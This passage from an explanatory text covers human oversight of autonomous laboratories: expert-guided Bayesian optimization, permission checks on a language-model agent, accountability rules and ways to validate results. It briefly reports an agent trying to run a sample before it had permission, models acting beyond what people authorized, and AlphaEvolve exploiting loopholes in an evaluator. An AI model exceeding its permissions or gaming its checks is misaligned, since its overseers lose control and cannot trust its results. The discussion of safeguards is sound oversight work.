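where n is the number of trials so far and β is a constant that people set. As n grows, the exponent approaches zero and the multiplier approaches 1, so her belief gradually stops mattering.

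Suppose the chemist thinks candidate A is twice as promising as candidate B, so π is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and β is 5. Their expected improvements are again 2.17 and 2.30. After 5 trials, the optimizer halves B's score to 1.15 and picks A. If the same two candidates came up after 100 trials, B would score 2.22 and the optimizer would pick it. After 12 trials, B would still score only 1.72, so in a laboratory that can run only a dozen trials, her belief would still decide the choice at the end. Her belief loses influence as the number of trials grows, whether or not the results support it.

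Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) write in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* that such methods consult the expert only once and don't guarantee her a say in which recipes the system runs.

### A choice among good but different candidates

Their own method brings the expert back in every round. The optimizer finds the recipe with the highest acquisition score, then looks for a few others (three, in most of their tests) that score well but differ from it and from each other. It measures difference by the determinant of the table of correlations between the recipes, which for two recipes with correlation r is 1 − r². In the earlier temperature example, trials 10 °C apart had a correlation of 0.88 and trials 40 °C apart had 0.14, which gives determinants of 0.22 and 0.98. The software works out the best trade-offs between total score and difference,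 then chooses the one where making the recipes more different starts to lower the total score sharply.

The expert sees past results and each candidate's score and forecast, then picks a candidate to run. The candidates always include the optimizer's top choice, so she can fall back on the ordinary method.

How much skill a person needs to choose well among a system's candidates depends on the problem. In Savage and del Rio Chanona (2023), *Expert-guided Bayesian Optimisation for Human-in-the-loop Experimental Design of Known Systems*, a simulated chooser who picked at random from four candidates did about as well as ordinary optimization, and only one who always picked the worst candidate did worse. The 2024 results were less favorable on problems with two variables and no noise, where the chooser had to find the best candidate 75% of the time to beat the ordinary method. With heavy noise,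 even random picks beat it, probably because they add exploration.

Savage and del Rio Chanona also tested the method on six chemical engineering postgraduates, who spent 32 rounds on a simulated reactor or bioprocess. On average, the students beat the ordinary optimizer. But they could also propose up to eight starting recipes, and much of the gain on the bioprocess came at that stage, so the study leaves unclear how much the choice among candidates added.

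The participants' comments may be more useful than the averages. People who work with such a system seem to want a way to reject its suggestions. One participant said, "I wish I could say that I don't like any of the solutions." Another knowingly ran a bad recipe because the software would otherwise have kept suggesting it.

### Accepting or rejecting each suggestion

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, ask the expert only whether a recipe is worth running. They describe her opinion of each recipe by a number g, which sets her chance of rejecting it:

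chance of rejection = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

She is equally likely to accept or reject when g is 0, and she rejects 88% of the time when g is 2 and 12% when g is −2. The software can't observe g directly, so it keeps every curve for g that fits her past answers nearly as well as the best one does. These curves give a range of plausible g values for each recipe, which is wide where she has answered few questions.

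A round then goes as follows, with high results counted as good:

1. The software finds the ordinary candidate, which has the highest upper confidence bound.
2. It finds a second candidate, the expert-favored one, by subtracting λ times the lowest plausible g from each recipe's upper confidence bound and taking the highest total.
3. It checks that the expert-favored candidate could still be the best recipe, meaning that its optimistic forecast is at least as high as the best pessimistic forecast for any recipe. It also checks that the ordinary candidate's standard deviation is no more than η times that of the expert-favored one. (Xu and colleagues use η = 3.)
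4. If either check fails, it runs the ordinary candidate without asking anyone.
5. If both succeed, it asks the expert about her candidate, unless it can already predict her answer closely enough. It runs the recipe if she accepts. If she rejects it, the software records the answer and starts the round again.

The weight λ rises when the expert would probably reject even the candidate meant to please her, and falls otherwise. It keeps the candidates close to her taste, but the checks in step 3, not λ, measure whether her taste is good.

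Suppose the ordinary candidate, B, has a predicted yield of 68% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chemist prefers candidate C, predicted at 70% with a standard deviation of 6, and the best pessimistic forecast for any recipe is 72%. If forecasts range one standard deviation either side of the prediction, C could reach 76%, which is above 72%, and B's standard deviation is less than three times C's, so the software runs C. After a few trials near C, its prediction might still be 70% but its standard deviation only 3. C could still reach 73%, but B's standard deviation is now more than three times C's, so the software runs B. If those trials had also lowered C's prediction to 65%, C could reach only 68% and would fail the comparison with 72% as well.

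The algorithm runs trials where the expert suggests and moves elsewhere when the results there don't justify continuing. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether she is a good adviser, but people still set η, and a larger η allows for more error in her advice.

### What the two guarantees promise

Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. Under the handover guarantee, the number of questions the software asks the expert grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the share of rounds that need her falls toward zero.

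This limit is weak in practice. With the kernel from the temperature example, the bound grows as (ln T)^(3(d + 1)), where T is the number of rounds and d the number of variables. For three variables and 200 rounds, that comes to about 490 million, before multiplying by an unknown constant, and the software can't ask more than 200 questions in 200 rounds. The experiments are better evidence. In the battery test described below, the software stopped asking questions partway through, while three rival methods kept asking until the end. On an artificial function with five variables, the number of questions hadn't leveled off after 200 rounds.

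The software keeps using its model of the expert after it stops asking her questions, so the model leaves out anything she learns later. Xu and colleagues tried discarding her older answers, but this helped little and made the software ask her many more questions.

The no-harm guarantee applies to total regret, defined here as the sum of every trial's gap from the best possible result. If the surrogate's assumptions hold, then with high probability this sum grows at no worse a rate than it would without the expert, even if her advice is as bad as possible.

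A rate describes only long-run performance. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the total gap from the best possible result after n trials is at most c√n, so the average gap is at most c/√n. Bad advice can raise c without changing the rate, and if c doubles, the bound needs four times as many trials to fall to the same average. In the proof, an ordinary trial can miss the best possible result by at most the width of its own forecast range, but an expert-favored trial can miss it by up to 1 + η widths, or four when η is 3. This guarantee, like CoExBO's, therefore gives little protection to a laboratory with 12 runs, which could waste most of them on bad advice.

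The guarantee also does not cover the damage that any one experiment might do. Regret measures only lost yield, so a run that destroys the reactor counts the same as any other run with zero yield.

Xu and colleagues doubt that any method can guarantee both protection from bad advice and a speed-up from good advice. They describe a variant in which the software never runs a recipe it is confident the expert would reject. Its regret bound shrinks in proportion to the share of recipes the expert rules out, but an expert who is wrong could permanently rule out the best recipe.

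### The battery test

Four researchers with postdoctoral-level knowledge of lithium-ion batteries took part in the main test. Each of its four tasks was to find the electrolyte that conducts ions best by adjusting three variables, such as the salt concentration and the ratio of two solvents. Xu and colleagues expected the experts to know a good deal about two of the electrolytes, a standard mixture and a variation with an unusual solvent (methyl acetate). They expected the experts to know less about the other two, a polymer filled with ceramic particles and an ionic liquid (a salt that is liquid without any solvent).

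On the first two tasks, the method beat the ordinary optimizer, the experts choosing alone, and three earlier collaborative methods, including CoExBO. None of the experts had worked with methyl acetate, but they reasoned from similar solvents that the best salt concentration would be around 1.5 molar, and the actual best was 1.35 molar.

On the other two tasks, experts choosing alone did worse than random sampling. They expected the polymer's conductivity to rise steadily with the amount of ceramic and to peak at an intermediate particle size, partly because small particles clump together. In the data, conductivity peaked at an intermediate amount of ceramic and rose steadily as the particles got smaller. Clumping did matter, but the experts were wrong about which variable it affected. Methods that relied heavily on their advice did poorly, while the new method did about as well as the ordinary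 optimizer.

The study by Xu and colleagues is a good demonstration that the same people can give excellent advice on one material and harmful advice on a related one, but it is a weaker test of how people work with the software. The researchers made no electrolytes, and their "measurements" came from a model fitted to published data. Each expert labeled 50 random recipes beforehand, and a model fitted to those labels then answered in the expert's place. Nobody accepted or rejected a suggestion during a campaign, so we don't know whether real experts would have grown tired, changed their minds or started to defer to the software.

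### Authority over the instrument

In this method, the software runs the ordinary candidate without the expert's approval, so the expert can never veto it. That is reasonable when a bad run wastes only one trial. When a run could injure someone or damage an instrument, a laboratory needs separate rules about who may start which runs.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built such rules around a language-model agent at the University of Toronto. The reaction they studied turns p-toluidine into an azo dye. The agent proposed a screen of six oxidants at four amounts each, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared the 28 wells, including four controls. The agent's main job was to decide the order in which an instrument measured the wells, to read the results and to rank the oxidants. The instrument separates each mixture and then weighs its molecules.

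Before the campaign, a researcher approves the objective, metric, measurement method, injection volume, number of injections and permitted wells. She must also switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent can then request measurements without her approval for each one, but ordinary software checks every request against these limits and the state of the instrument before the instrument runs it.

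The agent made 465 tool calls during the campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. In one case, the agent tried to run a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission, then posted the request in the project's chat for her to review. The other 11 were closer to scheduling problems, such as repeated calls, wells already in the queue, and clashes with another session on the instrument, so the count doesn't mean that the checks prevented 12 accidents.

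The campaign used 20 injections. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted nearly eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. It flagged two wells as failed sample transfers and a third as a poor sample, and chemists agreed with its failure assignments.

The weakest point was that the limits constrained the agent but not the researcher. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record, outside the approval step. It did no harm, since 20 injections turned out to be enough. Liu and colleagues also never tested the emergency stop, and their checks cover operations but not chemistry, so a hazardous reaction inside the approved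 limits would get through.

Checks outside the model matter more now because in 2026 AI companies reported several cases of their own models acting beyond what people had authorized.

A person reviews the instructions from AutoLabs, the planner for the Big Kahuna robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, before the robot executes them. Before that, a language model compares the draft with a checklist, including units, timing and transfers between plates, and can repeat this until it finds no more errors. This self-check is useful but not independent, because a language model also wrote the draft.

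Tests of AutoLabs show that involving a person can improve results or make them worse, depending on the person's expertise. According to R&D World, an expert systems engineer working with the system got much better results than it did alone, but still overlooked a missing stirring speed, cap settings on the wrong plate, and an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's clarifying questions, the instructions were less accurate than those the system produced alone. The tests covered five experiments on one machine, and the robot fully carried out only two of them, so the effects could easily differ in size elsewhere.

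### Dividing the decisions

These cases suggest giving each decision to whoever can judge it and would notice if it went wrong.

| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, score and limits | People who know what they want the result for | An optimizer can't tell that a score misses the goal |
| Starting recipes and ranges | Experts, if the process resembles ones they know | Their knowledge is worth most when there is little data |
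| Next trial within the limits | Software, with expert advice that it can learn to discount | A failed trial costs little, and the measurement shows it |
| Any trial that could hurt someone or use up something scarce | A named person with a veto | The score leaves out this kind of loss |
| Changes to the limits | Whoever approved them, on the record | Otherwise nobody has approved the campaign that is running |
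| Claims at the end | People who can read the data themselves | A wrong claim sets off no alarm |

The line between the third and fourth rows is the hardest to draw, because the limits that define it have to be set before the campaign, when nobody knows which recipes the search will reach.

### Who answers for the result?

Authors answer for the claims they publish. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, says that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. When the A-Lab's count of new compounds had to be lowered, its scientists published the correction. Authors still answer for publishing a software analysis that they couldn't have checked.

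Laboratory heads decide most of what makes checking possible, including who reviews the output, how much time reviewers have and whether students still learn to do the work by hand. If a head installs a system that produces 40 claims in two weeks and assigns one student to check them, the head is more responsible for the result than the student.

Vendors know the most about how their software fails but may have little liability to the laboratory. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company that loses a batch of wafers to a bad recipe would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, so before signing, a buyer should ask for the right to see logs, settings and notices of known faults.

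Leonel da Silva and colleagues propose that researchers register the model, its training data and the plan for validating results before a high-stakes project begins. They also propose that journals use a checklist requiring authors to disclose the model's limitations and share their code, and that funders require applicants to explain how people will oversee the work.

Registration suits Bayesian optimization fairly well. A team can register the score, the ranges, the acquisition function and the rule for throwing out bad measurements in advance, though not the individual trials, which the system chooses as it runs. A language-model planner is harder to register because the team usually doesn't know the training data and may not know when the provider has changed the model. The proposals for registration are sensible, but nobody has shown that it would catch errors like the A-Lab's.

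Leonel da Silva and colleagues also argue that governments have promoted AI in science much faster than they have written rules for it, and point out that China's interim rules on generative AI leave out scientific research. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, but its Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can override the output, stop the system and stay aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

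These duties don't apply yet, and they probably won't cover most laboratories when they do. Choosing experiments isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose chat model doesn't get that exemption just because a chemist uses it, but the duties for such models fall mainly on the companies that provide them.

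Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since the bracket study suggests that people can know how reliable an adviser is without knowing which of its advice to follow.

### When is a sign-off real?

A person can approve every step without controlling any of them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

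A sign-off is real only if the person giving it could have refused for a good reason. They need the competence to spot a problem, which the non-experts using AutoLabs lacked. They also need access to more than the system's own summary, and enough time to examine it. Finally, they must be able to refuse without too much trouble. The postgraduates who disliked all their options had no way to reject them, and a student who has to explain every refusal to an impatient supervisor is not much freer to refuse.

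Requiring more approvals can make people review each one less carefully. If Liu's agent had needed approval for each of its 13 overnight wells, someone would have had to wake up repeatedly to approve measurements that posed almost no risk, and would soon have stopped reading the requests. It is better for Liu to approve the agent's limits once, during the day, provided that she understands what she is approving.

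Setting a good injection limit can be harder than it looks. Liu and colleagues used the recorded measurements to replay the campaign with different limits. Under tighter limits, the agent typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran the 28-injection case only once, so the slower search may have been chance. But a researcher who approved a generous limit to be safe could have slowed the search without knowing it.

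A laboratory can also test its reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has approved 200 protocols in a row without changing any. If 2% of protocols contained a serious error, the chance that all 200 were free of serious errors would be under 2%, so either the system's error rate is lower or she is missing errors. Her record can't show which. The laboratory could find out by adding a few protocols with known errors to her queue, in a dry run that never reaches the robot, and counting how many she sends back.

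## How can a suggestion or result be checked without being understood?

A laboratory can learn how often a reviewer misses errors by planting some in her queue, without knowing why she misses them. It can test an autonomous experimentation system similarly, by giving it problems with known answers, comparing its predictions with new measurements, and trying to reproduce some of its results. How much testing is worthwhile depends on how people will use the output.

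Running a suggested recipe also checks it, and a failure usually wastes one trial. In the etching game a recipe cost $1,000 to run, so a separate check at the same price could never have saved money, even on a recipe that was certain to fail. Recipes that could hurt someone still need the veto described earlier. A wrong claim at the end of a campaign can do far more damage than a failed recipe, because other people plan their own work around it.

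It helps a team to write down exactly what it is claiming. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes pairing every claim with the stronger claim that the evidence does not support. A self-driving laboratory's results might support the claim that it reached its targets under stated criteria. More work would be needed to claim that the material is new, that the team knows why it forms, or that it is ready for use. The paper presents a conceptual framework and does not test it, but the pairing takes only a few minutes and shows which further check each stronger claim would need.

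### Before a campaign

A chemist can first test the system on a reaction whose best conditions her group already knows. She withholds the answer, gives the system the same budget it would have in the real campaign, and sees how close it gets. One success may be luck, so she should repeat the search, which requires no new experiments if someone has already recorded the result of every combination of conditions. If the planner is a language model, she should use unpublished data, because a published answer may have been in the model's training data.

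The software that interprets the results needs its own test, which should include samples without the target. Otherwise, a program that finds the target in every sample would pass.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar problems. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, rebuilt a published model that predicts the size of the droplets a microfluidic device (a chip with hair-thin channels) will make. Its average error was 5.3% on measurements held out at random from the model's own table of 868, and 11.0% on 64 measurements from other published work. The model's uncertainty ranges, which were meant to contain 90% of results, contained 91% of the held-out ones but only 55% of the outside ones. A laboratory that had run only the usual held-out test would therefore have trusted ranges that missed almost half of the outside results.

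Finding an error this large doesn't take many trials. Suppose the chemist records the model's 90% range for each of 20 new recipes, runs them all, and distrusts the ranges if 14 or fewer results fall inside them. If the ranges are accurate, she will wrongly distrust them about 1% of the time. If they contain only 55% of results, she will correctly distrust them about 94% of the time. Twenty trials are too few to reliably tell 90% from 85%, but most decisions don't require that precision.

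The 20 recipes have to come from the new setting. None of the statistics Zhang computed without new measurements could certify individual candidates. After up to 20 measurements in the new setting, retraining brought the model's error back to within 1.25 times its original level in 94% of the cases where the chemistry had changed, 90% where the laboratory had changed, and 40% where the device had changed. A stricter reading of Zhang's own rules cuts the 94% to 27%. The paper is a one-author preprint that replays public tables without running any experiments. For several tests, though, Zhang took the unusual precaution of setting aside the true results before starting the analysis and looking at them only once, to prevent repeated adjustment of the model until it passed.

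### During a campaign

Control samples are the simplest protection against drift. In the earlier example, a detector's reading rose by 0.1% per trial over 120 trials. Suppose the operators make every tenth trial a repeat of one standard recipe, which uses a tenth of the trials. If single readings scatter by 3%, the 12 control readings will show a trend about four times its standard error, which is easy to detect. A control that should give nothing, such as a well without the catalyst, can also reveal contamination.

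Replicates show how much results vary between runs of the same recipe, so the team can use them to check whether the surrogate model's noise setting is realistic. They are more informative when the runs use different batches of reagent on different days, because two droplets made a minute apart share most possible sources of error.

Some trials should also be random. The system picks recipes partly because their forecasts are high, which makes it more likely to pick those it has overestimated. The results of chosen trials therefore tend to fall short of their forecasts, even if the model is accurate on average. A dozen randomly chosen recipes give a fairer test of the model's predicted ranges across the whole search space, and they show whether the optimizer does better than random selection.

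These checks can still miss a cause that nobody records. Suppose a reaction yields 80% on dry days and 60% on humid ones, half the days are humid, and the system has no humidity reading. Its best forecast is 70%, which is wrong by 10 points every day. In *Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control*, Peng (2026) proves that no controller can get its expected squared error below the variation that its records leave unexplained. Adding a humidity sensor would lower that limit, while more computing would not. Peng suggests an audit that lists such variables before a procedure is automated, because chemists at the bench often notice the color of a mixture, the texture of a precipitate or the age of a reagent without writing it down. The theorem assumes a known model and an ideal controller, and Peng has tried the audit only in simulations and calculations.

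*AEGIS* (2026), which presents software for checking and monitoring liquid-handling robots, describes two ways a run can fail without raising an alarm. The instructions may be valid code but wrong for the assay, such as adding two reagents in the wrong order. Or the instructions may be right but a pipette tip may pick up air, which the robot's log won't show. A camera or a weighing step can catch the second fault, but the software can catch the first only if somebody has specified what the assay requires.

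Complete logs let someone else replay the system's choices after the campaign, but a replay can't confirm that the measurements were right. If a robot delivered the wrong vial in trial 7, the replay will reproduce every later choice the mistake affected.

### Why the best result is usually too good

Suppose a system tests 100 recipes once each, all of which truly yield 70%, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest reading will be about 77.5% on average, because the largest of 100 random errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations. The team would report an improvement of 7.5 points even though all the recipes were equally good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

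The curse is milder when the recipes really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that choose among changes to themselves, gives a formula that applies here if errors and true values both follow bell curves:

expected overstatement = (1 − h) × s × k

Here s is the standard deviation of the readings, h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and k is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are readings, about 2.5 for 100. If the true yields vary with a standard deviation of 4 points and the error is still 3, then s is 5 and h is 16/25, or 0.64. On average, the best reading is 82.5 and its recipe's true yield is about 78.0, so the reading is 4.5 points too high. An optimizer that spends its later trials on small variations of one good recipe is closer to the first case, because many candidates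 are nearly equal and the winner's lead is mostly luck.

Replacing an established recipe carries the same risk. Suppose a new recipe is 3 points worse than the current one, and the measured difference between them has a standard error of 3 points. The new recipe will look better about 16% of the time. In those cases, it will seem about 1.6 points better on average, an error of about 4.6 points.

An option with an inflated reading can still be a good choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimate from the loss from picking the wrong option. In the example with 100 equal recipes, the loss is zero because any pick was as good as any other. The inflated estimate causes harm later, when somebody sets a production target of 77.5% or another laboratory fails to reproduce that figure.

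Adjusting the estimate downward is a partial remedy. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) does this for online experiments at Meta, where the same data are often used both to pick a treatment and to estimate its effect. A Gaussian process with the right noise setting has a similar effect, because its forecast for the winning recipe is usually lower than the raw reading. But the correction is only as reliable as the model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data, yet the option it picks as best achieves nothing, because the model is wrong about the region that the search moves into, which the past data barely cover.

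Repeating the winner is more dependable, provided the team uses only the new readings. In the example with equal recipes, averaging the original 77.5 with one repeat gives about 73.8, still almost 4 points too high. Repeating several of the top recipes is better than repeating only the winner. Four repeats of each of the top five would take 20 trials and cut the error of each average to 1.5 points. Picking the best of those five averages would still cause a small winner's curse, with the new winner averaging about 71.7.

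### A different method and a known explanation

*Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports an ordinary repeat of experiment 41, run after the campaign. The experiment had come close to the target of ten-sided gold particles about 5 nanometers across. The scattering patterns of the original, the repeat and the target were broadly consistent. This is good evidence of repeatability, meaning that the same equipment gives the same result. The researchers left reproducibility, meaning that different equipment gives the same result, for later work.

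Repeating a trial on the same equipment catches random errors but not a consistent one, like the one in the perovskite campaign. Catching a consistent error takes an independent check, which doesn't use the system's own model or analysis, such as an electrical measurement of a film that the system judged by its color. If the system's analysis and a second method each miss 10% of wrong claims, together they miss only 1% when their failures are unrelated, but still 10% when they fail on the same samples.

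*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for a network of autonomous laboratories, similarly recommends checking high-consequence actions against measurements that the AI agent does not control. It also distinguishes verification from validation against physical reality, since a laboratory could log every step correctly, pass verification, and still be wrong about what is in the vial.

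The last check is whether something already known explains the result. The team lists the ordinary explanations (a known compound, an impurity, a change of reagent batch), then asks whether the evidence rules each one out. The A-Lab's critics did this by hand, but some of the work may be automatable. The roadmap describes an AI agent for analysing X-ray diffraction. Its developers score it on producing credible fits and on flagging cases outside its scope, which reduces the incentive to force a match.

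### How many results to check

A laboratory that can't check every claim can check a random sample. Suppose its staff check 30 claims and find no errors. If a fraction p of all claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 30 would be (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%. After n checks with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, so getting it below 1% takes about 300 such checks.

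The bound assumes that the checks find every error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 19%. It also assumes a random sample, so staff shouldn't choose which claims to check, and should draw the sample only after the system has recorded its claims. The bound is tighter for a small, finished batch. If a campaign produced 40 claims in all and 30 chosen at random pass, the laboratory can be 95% confident that at most two of the 40 are wrong. The count has to start again when the team changes to a new kind of material, a new instrument or a new version of the planner.

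Whether to check a particular claim is a question of cost. Checking pays when

p × L × c > k

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss if people act on a wrong claim, c is the chance that the check catches the error, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose L is $50,000, c is 90% and k is $1,000.

| Chance the claim is wrong | Expected loss that the check avoids | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
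|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,500 | $1,000 | Yes |
| 2.2% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Break-even |
| 1% | $450 | $1,000 | No |

The 30 clean checks are not enough to justify stopping. That decision depends on the laboratory's best estimate of the error rate, not the upper bound. One common estimate after n clean checks, Laplace's rule of succession, is 1/(n + 2), or about 3.1% for 30 checks. This is above the break-even point of 2.2%, and it takes 44 clean checks to get below it. A more cautious laboratory that wants the 95% upper bound under 2.2% would need about 134. Even then, it should keep sampling a few claims, because otherwise nobody would notice if the error rate rose.

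The loss, L, is the hardest number to estimate. If ten groups each spend $50,000 building on a false claim, L is $500,000, and the check is worth $4,500 even at an error rate of 1%. People who publish a result rarely bear all of this loss, so they have an incentive to check too little. False alarms add to the cost of checking. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of good claims and each false alarm costs $10,000 in delay, then at a 10% error rate the total cost of the check is $1,450, still much less than it saves.

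Ferreira da Silva and colleagues write that an agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and should grow only as auditable evidence of its reliability accumulates. They don't calculate how much evidence is needed, but a laboratory could do so for each type of action using the rule above.

### When a program can do the checking

Checking takes the least effort when a computer can do it. In FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models write programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. FunSearch changed functions of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines.

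Google DeepMind (2025) reports that one AlphaEvolve program had been helping to schedule jobs in the company's data centers for over a year and had recovered, by the company's own figure, an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The company lists interpretability, debuggability and predictability among the advantages of human-readable code. Such code has these advantages over a neural network's weights because an engineer can look for cases the program handles badly before it runs.

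A good test matters more than readable code, however. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a solution, and they acknowledge that these programs are hard to interpret. But the programs output a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points, and anyone can check its properties without knowing how the search found it.

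The evaluator can still be wrong. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the problem setup. For example, an evaluator may have to confirm that a function is never negative, but check it only at certain points. A long enough search can find a function that is positive at those points and negative in between. That function would get an excellent score with no sign of the problem.

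For one problem, the researchers checked a result in several ways. They wanted small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a finite version of three-dimensional space. AlphaEvolve proposed a construction, and the evaluator measured its size for many prime numbers. Another Google system, Deep Think, then derived a formula for the size and a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the measured sizes for several primes, and in one case used a third system, AlphaProof, to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, so the researchers checked the proof themselves.

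Setting up a good evaluator also takes expertise. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and that AlphaEvolve always did much better with a subject expert than with a non-expert. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent significant effort over many months finding the hidden constraints needed to steer it to valid solutions. These accounts could both be true if experts can write a first evaluator quickly but need much longer to find out what it leaves out.

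A laboratory can't do most of this. A computer can't settle whether a powder is a new compound or a film will last for years, and an independent test may take weeks and use up the sample. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think this is why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation. The cost rule supports this explanation, since almost every result is worth checking when a check costs a few cents. In physical work, it makes sense to automate the cheap checks, such as units, controls and mass balance (whether the products weigh as much as the ingredients), and save the expensive ones for results people intend to use.

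### Which proposals anyone has tried

Many of the checks above need records that laboratories don't keep in a common form. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a log in which every event has an identifier and a link to the events that caused it. Each entry would include the measurements with their units and calibration, the action requested, the device's response, the safety decision, any operator override, and the software version and random seed. People could then replay a run by rechecking the rules without moving anything, by running it in a simulator, or by repeating it on the real equipment with a person approving each permitted operation.

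A log like this could distinguish a bad suggestion from a faulty device, which a table of recipes and scores can't do. Most of it is still a design, though Zhang, Wu and colleagues have built the control software and basic logging. They have not yet validated a replay from start to finish, trained the robot-control model, published benchmark results or tested safety on hardware. They also warn that somebody with privileged access could alter the current log, so an auditor who doubts the laboratory would need stronger protection.

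Shared standards have come somewhat further. The SiLA 2 standard already lets software control instruments from different makers in a common way, and in 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published a vocabulary for recording where data came from. Much less exists above the level of instrument control and data records. A year after publishing their 2025 roadmap, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues scored its 14 milestones and marked none as achieved, six as partly achieved, seven as open and one as reframed. The scores are provisional, but the group was assessing its own plan, which makes it more believable that no milestone had been fully achieved. They have since added milestones for verification throughout an experiment and for a reproducibility benchmark, both due within the first year of a two-year plan.

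*Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (Amirian, Dale and colleagues, 2025) scored 63 published studies on seven principles, including transparency, robustness to noise and whether a model works on unfamiliar data. The median score was 5 out of 7. Fairness, which here includes whether the training data favor some classes of material over others, was the principle that studies using Bayesian methods most often left out, and only five of them discussed it directly. Each study got one point for every principle it appeared to address, whether or not the method worked. None of the seven principles requires a team to repeat its best experiment.
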